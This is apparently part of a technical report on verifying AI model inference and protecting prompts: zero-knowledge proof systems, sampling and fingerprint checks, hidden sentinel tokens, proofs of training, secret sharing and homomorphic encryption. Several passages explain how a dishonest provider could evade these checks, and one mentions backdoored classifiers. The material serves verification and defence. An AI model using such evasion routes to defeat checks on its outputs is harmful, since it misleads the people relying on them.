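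The numbers must also stay below the prime. Modulo 17, a result of 20 looks the same as 3, and a dishonest prover could exploit this. Sable's prime is about 2³¹, and a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹. This margin is small, so Solberg had to prove a limit for every step.

Conversion reduces accuracy somewhat. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. The converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals in tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

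### DeepProve: one proof for a whole reply

In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) presented what they say is the first system to efficiently prove all the tokens of a language model's reply. Several of them work at Lagrange Labs, which develops proof systems.

A language model runs again for each new token, so proving every run separately would take 500 proofs for a 500-token reply, most of them covering the same text. DeepProve instead proves a single run over the finished text. This run gives the model's prediction at every position, because each prediction depends only on the text before it.

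The tested models are small. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has 124 million parameters in this version, and Google's Gemma 3 has 270 million. DeepProve proved about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Xia and colleagues list two CPU machines, one with an AMD EPYC 9254 server processor and one with a Ryzen 9, and assume these speeds come from the faster one. Verification took 1 to 3.7 seconds.

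At that rate, a 300-token reply from GPT-2 would take about 1 minute 43 seconds to prove. Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens per minute, or about 31 per second, by splitting the work among several machines. The proof is finished sooner, but each token still needs a lot of computing.

### zkGPT and zkAgent on the same terms

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a single run of GPT-2, which generates one new token, in under 25 seconds. That was 185 times as fast as ZKML, an earlier general-purpose system.

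*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole transcript at once, as DeepProve does. It also covers the model's tools, such as a database it queries while answering. Without that coverage, a provider could run the right model but feed it invented search results. zkAgent produced a proof for a coding assistant session in 99.74 seconds.

| | zkGPT | DeepProve | zkAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
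| One proof covers | One run of the model | A whole reply | A whole transcript, with tool calls |
| Proving time for GPT-2 | 21.8 s per run | 0.34–0.47 s per token | 0.30–0.40 s per token |
| Verification | Not comparable | 1–3.7 s | 0.42 s |
| Processor | Intel Xeon 6126 | AMD EPYC 9254 and Ryzen 9 | Intel Xeon 6982P-C |

The two newer systems are about equally fast. They ran on different processors, and the lower zkAgent figure comes from a later version of the paper, so the table doesn't show which design is better.

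zkAgent's reported advantage over zkGPT is 767-fold, which implies about 307 seconds per token for zkGPT, not 21.8. The likely explanation is text length. Xia and colleagues infer that zkGPT's own test used only 32 tokens, while zkAgent's used 512, and zkGPT has to prove the whole text again for every new token. The 767-fold figure is therefore fair for long replies but much too high for short ones.

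### How far this is from ordinary inference

None of these three papers gives a simple ratio of proving time to normal running time, but we can estimate it roughly. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-2 needs about 250 million. A server processor that sustained 500 billion operations per second while handling many tokens at once would need half a millisecond per token. DeepProve's 0.34 seconds is about 700 times as long. Many server processors are faster than that, so the true ratio could well be above 1,000.

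Proofs take longer for larger models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, a 2026 study of number formats, timed proofs for three sizes of GPT-2 with 16 tokens of text. The smallest took 104 seconds and the largest, which has about six times as many parameters, took 526, so time grew almost in proportion to size.

Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, uses about 17 billion parameters for each token, 137 times as many as GPT-2. If DeepProve's proving time grew in proportion, one token would take about 47 seconds to prove and a 300-token answer almost four hours. Leading AI companies' best models may well be larger, but the companies don't publish their sizes.

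### FlashProve and the move to GPUs

DeepProve's speeds were out of date by the end of 2026. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by Anthropic and researchers from several other institutions, announced FlashProve, which runs on a GPU and proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only part of its network for each token, so the prover's work depends on the 17 billion parameters in use rather than the full 400 billion.

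| | FlashProve | Attestable | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Tokens proved per second | About 111 | 53–77 | 44 |
| GPU | One H100 | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 4.4–7.9 MiB | 135 MiB |
| Verification | 17 s | 0.16–0.65 s | 19 s |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes, according to the company | No |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 16,384 tokens |

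Proving has become considerably faster. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf, an earlier system, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

The Attestable column deserves less confidence than the others. The company hasn't published its code, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the company hasn't named its proof system or released a security analysis, so outsiders can't check its soundness claims.

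FlashProve reaches its top speed when it proves 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). It proves a single request at only 17 tokens per second. The hospital would get its answer immediately and the proof later.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times the GPU time that vLLM needs on eight H100s. The vLLM figure is for reading a prompt, which takes less GPU time per token than generating text, so the overhead should be lower in a real conversation. Solberg measures Sable at 41 to 50 times ordinary inference and estimates that a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents.

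A provider that proved every answer would still need dozens of GPUs for proving for each GPU that serves customers. It could instead let customers demand proofs for a random 1% of answers after receiving them, which at FlashProve's rate would take about as much GPU time as serving. A provider that cheated on 500 answers would then have a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, chance of facing at least one demand it couldn't meet, though one that swapped a single answer would escape detection 99% of the time.

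### What a FlashProve proof covers

Text length is also an obstacle. A patient record can easily exceed 1,024 tokens, and longer texts are harder to prove because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens each, but 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384 tokens.

FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely token. Commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic and choose among likely tokens at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. This is unsurprising given that Solberg cites mismatches at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts. If mismatches were independent, a 100-token reply would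 match at every position less than once in a thousand times. An honest provider therefore can't simply add FlashProve to its existing service.

By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the submitted text. Another setting checks every token of a reply but accepts some that are not the model's first choice, so a dishonest provider can partly steer the answer. Solberg adds that a reply cut short passes as a complete one, whereas Sable also proves that the model stopped where the reply ends and drew its random choices from an agreed seed.

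The software also needs scrutiny. The developers proved the protocol's security in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and wrote a slow verifier covered by those proofs. The fast verifier has given the same results in every test, but nobody has proved that it always will. Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights.

Sable has a different weakness because it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs could reveal a secret model's weights, so the current version suits only models whose weights are public.

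Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, is trying to prove which model produced a reply from an ordinary floating-point service, including the random choices made in generating it. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. Part of the argument that the fastest version hides the weights is unfinished.

### Rerunning or proving a sample

In the simplest check that takes little computation, an auditor with a copy of the weights picks some answers at random, recomputes them and compares the results. This misses cheating on any answer outside the sample. If the auditor allows for rounding differences, it can also miss small changes to the model. Some services have several providers compute the same answer and examine only their disagreements, which works as long as at least one provider is honest. The hospital can't do either check by itself because it doesn't have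 the weights.

Another approach samples parts of a single computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider uses a hash tree to commit to all the intermediate values. The verifier then picks random paths through the network, and the provider reveals the values along them.

For Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, Anchuri and colleagues measured 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the values and 12 milliseconds to verify the proof. zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove the same model's inference. The newer method is faster because its guarantee is weaker. It assumes that a substituted model's values differ enough for a random path to reveal the substitution, so a provider that altered only a few values would probably escape detection. The proof also reveals some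 of the weights.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses a modified version of DeepProve's code to commit to a whole run and prove only randomly chosen layers, for models up to Llama-2-70B. If the verifier checked eight of that model's 80 layers, a provider that cheated in just one layer would escape detection nine times out of ten, although replacing the whole model would be much harder to hide.

The provider must not be able to influence which layers are checked. If the choice depends only on the provider's commitment, a dishonest provider can keep changing harmless details until the sample misses the bad layer. Random numbers from an outside source prevent this.

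*NanoZK* (2026) also proves each layer separately and projects that proving all 12 layers of GPT-2 would take about 14 minutes. The proof is fully sound only if the verifier checks every layer.

### Comparing activation fingerprints

In TOPLOC, a method Solberg describes, the provider attaches a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing the text. A verifier with the weights runs the model over the same text and checks that the fingerprints roughly match. The comparison must be approximate because machines running the same model round differently, so a change smaller than the tolerance goes undetected.

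A fingerprint also doesn't prove which model generated the text. A provider could generate the reply with a cheap model, then run the expensive one over the finished text to get the right activations. This would still save money, because processing existing text costs less than generating it. To catch this substitution, the verifier also has to check that the expensive model would plausibly have chosen those tokens.

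### Hidden test tokens

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on services that use homomorphic encryption or secret sharing to hide the prompt from the server. Because the server can't read the prompt, a customer such as a hospital can include test questions in it without the server detecting them.

In their first protocol, published in February 2026, the hospital inserts three sentinel tokens at random positions. It arranges the prompt so that these tokens and the patient record don't affect each other. A trusted party has already computed the right model's scores for many such triples, and the hospital compares the server's scores with that list.

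Scores identify a model well. In experiments with Llama and Qwen models, running the same tokens in batches of different sizes changed the rounding, which moved the scores by a total distance of at most about 11. Storing the weights in 8 bits moved them by at least 3,499, and a single further training step moved them by at least 471. Pal and colleagues recommend a threshold of 15 to 20.

With secret sharing, the servers can still tell token positions apart, but they can't read the tokens. The chance of guessing the positions of all three sentinels in a 100-token prompt is 1 in 176,851. But a provider could process only half the tokens, return nonsense for the rest, and still pass about one time in eight, when all three sentinels fall in the processed half. Skipping a single token would succeed 97% of the time, though it would save almost no computation.

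The second protocol closes this gap by adding one of 100 secret noise patterns to every ordinary token. A small program trained to recognize the patterns reads them back from the server's results, and a provider that skipped a token would have to guess its pattern. The program is right about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, an honest provider would fail on 63% of 100-token prompts. The hospital would therefore have to tolerate some errors, which would also make cheating easier.

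Neither protocol detects cheating by servers that collude. In secret sharing, servers that pool their parts can read the prompt, find the sentinels and answer only those correctly. The protocols also assume public weights, and they don't prove that the provider chose randomly among likely tokens as agreed.

Pal and colleagues say the method adds little overhead to a private service, but the service itself is slow. It took 2,260 seconds to generate 100 tokens with Llama-2-7B. That was about 16 times as fast as zkLLM, which took 35,860 seconds, but FlashProve has since proved a larger model at more than 100 tokens per second. The method makes sense mainly for users, such as a hospital, that would use a private service anyway to hide their prompts.

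### Proofs about training

A proof of training would let others check the claims in a developer's provenance records. Training is harder to prove than inference because each step also computes and applies changes to the weights.

The existing systems prove small pieces of the process. VeriLoRA covers one step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. According to Xia and colleagues, a step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove on an A100 GPU for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as running the step. At 249 seconds per step, proving a modest run of 1,000 steps would take about 69 hours.

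Another system, zkLLMPoT, proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, rather than proving how the model was trained. The computation needed therefore doesn't depend on how long training took. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the operations that zkLLMPoT covers took 131 seconds. The proof wouldn't reveal what data the developer used.

No system can yet prove the full training of a leading model. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a design in which the developer commits to its data and starting weights, and then to intermediate results throughout the run. Equipment controlled by an auditor records a fingerprint of the traffic between servers. The auditor later picks training steps at random, and the developer proves that those steps followed the committed plan.

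The paper estimates that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because the GPUs would have to perform additions in a fixed order. The estimate excludes the cost of producing the proofs. The system in the title hasn't been built yet; the paper lists 13 open problems and estimates that a working prototype would take about 36 months. The design also can't monitor traffic between GPUs inside one server, and it doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which many developers now use.

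### A valid proof of a wrong answer

A proof of inference establishes that a particular model computed a particular output. If the model misreads a scan, the provider can still prove that the model produced the mistaken diagnosis. The provider can also prove the manipulated outputs of the backdoored classifiers of Goldwasser and her colleagues, because the backdoor is part of the committed weights. Even a complete proof of training would show only that the developer followed its stated procedure on the data it committed to, which could itself be wrong.

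## Computing on data the server cannot read: homomorphic encryption and secret sharing

Secret sharing and homomorphic encryption hide the patient record from the machines that process it, without relying on a processor maker. Secret sharing splits the record among several servers, while homomorphic encryption lets one server calculate on ciphertext. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't stop the provider from reading the record, and a TEE hides it only as long as the hardware resists attack.

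### Splitting a record between two servers

Suppose the record is two numbers, 4 and 5, the model is a single layer with weights 2 and 3, and the arithmetic is modulo 101. The correct output is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23.

1. Split. The hospital picks a random number, 70, as the first share of 4. The second share is 35, because 70 + 35 = 105, which is 4 modulo 101. It splits 5 into 90 and 16 in the same way.
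2. Send. Server A receives 70 and 90, and server B receives 35 and 16. Each sees only random-looking numbers.
3. Compute. Server A calculates 2 × 70 + 3 × 90 = 410, which is 6. Server B calculates 2 × 35 + 3 × 16 = 118, which is 17.
4. Combine. The hospital adds 6 and 17 and gets 23.

The servers didn't need to contact each other, because both knew the weights. If the model company wants to hide the weights too, it splits them into shares as well, and the servers have to multiply two secret numbers. Write x₁ and x₂ for the shares of x, and y₁ and y₂ for the shares of y:

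x × y = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂

Server A can calculate the first term and server B the last, but each middle term needs a share from both.

The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. A trusted dealer splits all three between the servers in advance. To multiply 4 by 5 with a = 3, b = 7 and c = 21, the servers exchange shares to work out the differences 4 − 3 = 1 and 5 − 7 = −2. These reveal nothing about 4 and 5, because neither server knows a or b. The product is then

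c + (x − a) × b + (y − b) × a + (x − a) × (y − b) = 21 + 7 − 6 − 2 = 20

Each server can calculate its share of this result on its own. But every multiplication uses up a triple and requires the servers to exchange messages before they can continue.

Non-linear functions need even more communication. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, but neither server can tell from its own share whether a number is negative. The servers have to convert their shares into shares of individual bits, jointly run the comparison on those, and convert the result back.

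### SPRINT: most of the time goes on the network

Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SPRINT*, measured these costs for RoBERTa-base, a text classifier with 125 million parameters. They used two rented CPU servers and simulated three kinds of network:

| Network | Bandwidth | Delay | Time for one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 3 gigabits per second | 0.8 ms | 32.6 s |
| Regional | 200 megabits per second | 40 ms | 310.8 s |
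| Global | 100 megabits per second | 80 ms | 613.4 s |

The servers exchanged 6.55 gigabytes in 1,813 rounds to classify a text of at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Sending that much data over the global network at 100 megabits per second takes about 524 seconds, so faster processors would barely speed up classification there.

Earlier systems needed more time and more data. On the local network, SHAFT took 51.2 seconds and used 10.46 gigabytes of traffic, while BOLT took 91 seconds and used 25.74 gigabytes. BOLT uses homomorphic encryption for matrix multiplication and secret sharing for the rest of the computation.

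SPRINT reduces traffic most by leaving about 99% of the weights public, which lets the servers process most of each layer separately, as in the example above. For the main linear layers, this cut traffic from 1.43 gigabytes to 0.02. Most of the remaining traffic comes from non-linear functions. GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, accounts for 4.36 gigabytes, or two-thirds of the total.

The design hides only the small set of weights that a company adds by fine-tuning a public model, so it doesn't suit a company that wants to keep its whole model secret. The company also has to fine-tune the model before it can offer the service. SPRINT adds noise during fine-tuning to provide differential privacy, which limits what the model can reveal about any one training record.

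Accuracy on one test of language understanding was 78.6%, compared with 83.5% for an earlier method that also used differential privacy. Capano and colleagues suspect they stopped training too early. Secret sharing itself reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. They tested only classification, so their results don't show how quickly the system could write an answer.

### Calculating on ciphertext

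With homomorphic encryption, the hospital encrypts the record, the server runs the model on the ciphertext, and only the hospital can decrypt the result. A toy version, far too weak for real use, shows how this can work. The secret key is 10,007. To encrypt a digit, the hospital adds a random multiple of 10, called noise, and a random multiple of the key:

- 2 becomes 2 + 30 + 5 × 10,007 = 50,067
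- 3 becomes 3 + 40 + 7 × 10,007 = 70,092

To decrypt, the hospital divides by the key, takes the remainder and reads its last digit.

| The server's calculation | Remainder | Decrypted digit | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,067 + 70,092 | 75 | 5 | 5 |
| 50,067 × 70,092 | 1,376 | 6 | 6 |
| 50,067 × 70,092 × 70,092 | 9,133 | 3 | 8 |

The noise grows slowly with addition and quickly with multiplication. In the last row, it has grown larger than the key, so the hospital gets the wrong digit. The correct digit is 8, because 2 × 3 × 3 = 18.

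Most encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, which handles approximate decimal numbers. After a multiplication, the server scales the ciphertext down to limit the noise. A ciphertext can be scaled only a limited number of times before the server has to perform a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping. In effect, bootstrapping runs the decryption formula while the data stays encrypted, which produces a ciphertext that can be scaled again.

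### Rebuilding a language model from sums and products

One CKKS ciphertext can hold 32,768 numbers, each in its own slot. The server can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot, or rotate the numbers to different slots, but it can't pick out a single number. It therefore has to rearrange matrix multiplication to use only these operations.

Suppose the layer above has a second output, with weights 1 and 4. For the inputs (4, 5), the outputs should be 23 and 24:

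- Multiply (4, 5) by (2, 4), which gives (8, 20).
- Rotate the inputs to (5, 4) and multiply by (3, 1), which gives (15, 4).
- Add the two results, which gives (23, 24).

Rotations are slow because each one requires a key switch, an operation that takes a lot of computation. *THOR*, by Moon, Yoo and colleagues, presents an arrangement that needs 180 key switches for one step of a language model, compared with 2,612 for the best earlier method based purely on homomorphic encryption.

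Softmax is harder because it uses exponentials and division, and CKKS has neither. The server approximates the exponential with a polynomial, which needs only additions and multiplications but is accurate only over a limited range. In THOR's test, the scores going into softmax could differ by up to 140. Moon and colleagues divided the scores by 8, used a polynomial for the smaller range, and recovered the exponential by squaring the result three times, rescaling along the way to keep the values within range.

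The server can divide by multiplying repeatedly. To find 1 ÷ 0.8, for example, it can start with x = 1 and repeatedly replace x with x × (2 − 0.8x). This gives 1.2, then 1.248, then 1.249997, very close to the exact answer of 1.25. THOR uses a refined version of this method.

An unusual input could fall outside the range where a polynomial is accurate. The result might then be badly wrong, and the server couldn't see the problem because the values are encrypted. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) list the effect of unusual and hostile inputs as a subject for further research.

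### THOR: ten minutes for 128 tokens

THOR's main experiment ran BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, on 128 encrypted tokens with one A100 GPU. It took 10.43 minutes, or about 626 seconds, of which bootstrapping took 54%. (Later papers cite 602 seconds.)

The task was to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. Accuracy fell from 85.29% to 84.80%, a difference of two sentence pairs in a test set of 408. Such a small difference could easily be chance, but the result shows the polynomials were accurate enough for this task.

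In the THOR experiment, BERT reads a passage and outputs a label, without generating text. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a rival system based on TEEs, nevertheless reports that THOR generates about 0.2 tokens per second. That figure almost certainly counts tokens read, since dividing the 128 input tokens by 626 seconds gives 0.2, so it doesn't measure how fast an encrypted model could generate text.

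Much of THOR's running time came from its software. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran THOR's method on one A100 in 24.6 seconds, about 24 times as fast as THOR did. Its compiler plans how to divide the work among GPUs and when to move data between them.

### Encrypted prompts for an 8-billion-parameter model

Researchers have since moved on to Llama-3-8B, a generative model from Meta. All the times below are for 128 encrypted tokens:

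| System | Model | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-base | One A100 | 626 s |
| TurboFHE | BERT-base | One A100 | 24.6 s |
| TurboFHE | BERT-base | Eight H100s | 4.9 s |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | Eight B200s | 43 s |
| Sylph | Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 20 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 s |

The Llama figures cover only processing the prompt, up to the point where the model can choose its first new token. Generating a full answer would take longer, and most patient records are much longer than 128 tokens.

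Without encryption, a single B200 does the same work in 0.02 seconds, so Cerium's 43 seconds on eight GPUs is about 17,000 times as much GPU time. A confidential GPU usually loses well under half its speed.

Memory is also a problem. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that Llama's weights would take up 112 terabytes when encoded for CKKS. They reduced this to 982 gigabytes by storing repeated patterns only once. That is still too much for one GPU, so the system has to keep fetching data from the server's main memory.

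TurboFHE processed the Llama prompt only 3.95 times as fast on eight GPUs as on one, partly because many bootstrapping operations have to wait for earlier ones to finish. On RTX 4090 cards, which have slow connections between them, splitting a single bootstrapping operation among several GPUs brought no benefit.

To generate text efficiently, a model keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache instead of reprocessing the whole text for each new token. *Cachemir* (2026) adds an encrypted KV cache for models up to Llama-3-8B. It estimates the total running time from measurements of separate parts, so the estimate may miss delays that appear only when the whole model runs.

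Outsiders can now test some of these systems, because the code for Cerium and Themis is public. Themis runs all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on a single H100. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Themis as the first open-source system to run Llama-3 end to end with CKKS on a GPU, but Cerium's earlier public release makes that claim doubtful.

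### Generating text with secret sharing

Researchers have also used secret sharing to run models of this size. The private service that Pal and colleagues used for their hidden test tokens took about 23 seconds per token with Llama-2-7B. Their fastest method ran on SIGMA, a two-server system from 2023. A three-server system ran a model of similar size in five minutes that same year, according to a paper that Moon and colleagues cite.

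SIGMA uses function secret sharing to reduce communication. The data is still split, and a dealer also splits each non-linear function into two keys, one for each server. The servers can then evaluate the function with few messages, but they need new keys for every request.

*FuseFSS* (2026) builds on this approach and tests it with two servers, each with one RTX PRO 6000 GPU, on inputs of 128 tokens. It reports the time to prepare the keys separately from the time to answer the request. A hospital comparing such systems should add the two times, unless the provider can prepare enough keys during quiet periods.

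Homomorphic encryption now looks faster in some comparisons, but the hardware differs greatly. Jayashankar and colleagues compare Cerium's 8.8 seconds for BERT-base on eight NVIDIA data-centre GPUs with BOLT's 91 seconds on two small CPU servers. The comparison shows that homomorphic encryption avoids the network bottleneck, but not that it needs less computing.

### Chips for homomorphic encryption

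Several research groups have designed chips for these calculations. On eight B200s, Cerium was about as fast as one design, CraterLake, and took 4.4 times as long as an eight-chip version of another, Cinnamon. (These ratios appear as speedups over the chips in one passage of the Cerium paper, which contradicts the paper's introduction.) The chips' figures come from simulations, not working hardware.

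Jayashankar and colleagues argue that these designs couldn't run Llama-3-8B anyway, because they follow a fixed schedule and can't bring in data that doesn't fit in their own memory.

### Combining cryptography with a TEE

Some designs gain speed by again relying on trusted hardware. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), a confidential virtual machine holds the prompt and sends disguised values to an ordinary GPU, which does the large multiplications.

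The GPU doesn't need the real values. In a simplified example, the CVM could hide the inputs 4 and 5 by adding 10 and 20, so the GPU calculates 2 × 14 + 3 × 25 = 103. If the CVM already has the result for the added numbers alone, 2 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 80, it subtracts 80 from 103 and gets 23, which equals 2 × 4 + 3 × 5.

*SpliTEE* (2026) also divides the work between a TEE and an unprotected GPU, but adds random noise to limit what someone with access to the GPU can learn. In its tests, running the whole model in a CPU's TEE took about 14 times as long as running it on the GPU, which is why splitting the work is appealing. But an attack that breaks into the TEE, like those on Intel and AMD processors, would expose the prompt.

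### Where these methods are in use

Both methods already work for small tasks. Since 2024, Apple has used homomorphic encryption for lookups such as identifying an unknown caller or a landmark in a photo. Capano and colleagues cite Firefox, which uses secret sharing to collect usage data through two independent servers so that neither sees an individual's data.

Small classifiers are also fast enough for many purposes. On one B200, Cerium classified an encrypted image in 0.46 seconds, with the same accuracy as without encryption. The model was ResNet-20, which is tiny by current standards, and the image was only 32 by 32 pixels.

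For larger models, Jayashankar and colleagues suggest tasks that don't need an immediate answer. A delay of tens of seconds would be too long for a doctor conversing with a chatbot, but a hospital could accept it when asking an outside company to estimate a patient's genetic risk of disease.

### What the hospital still has to assume

Secret sharing fails if the servers collude. In the first example, anyone who sees both 70 and 35 can add them and recover the 4. The hospital needs servers run by organisations that won't cooperate against it, even under a court order. The dealer has to be independent as well. In the multiplication example, the dealer knows that a is 3, so it could work out the 4 if it learned the difference of 1 from either server.

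With homomorphic encryption, the hospital doesn't have to worry about collusion, but CKKS is secure only as long as certain lattice problems stay hard. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave reassurance about the post-quantum standards, but it doesn't cover CKKS, which uses lattices in a different way. A provider could store the encrypted records and read them decades later if someone found a way to break the scheme.

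The model company may find homomorphic encryption less attractive than the hospital does. In Cerium and THOR, the server holds the weights unencrypted, so a cloud provider could still copy them. Jayashankar and colleagues exclude metadata from their guarantee, so the provider can see which model the hospital uses, how long each prompt is and how many tokens come back.

Neither method by itself proves that the answer is correct. If server B returned 18 instead of 17 in the first example, the hospital would get 24 and have no way to notice the error. Most of these systems assume that the servers follow the protocol and only try to learn from the data they receive. A hospital that doesn't want to rely on that assumption needs an additional check, such as a zero-knowledge proof or the hidden test tokens of Pal and colleagues.
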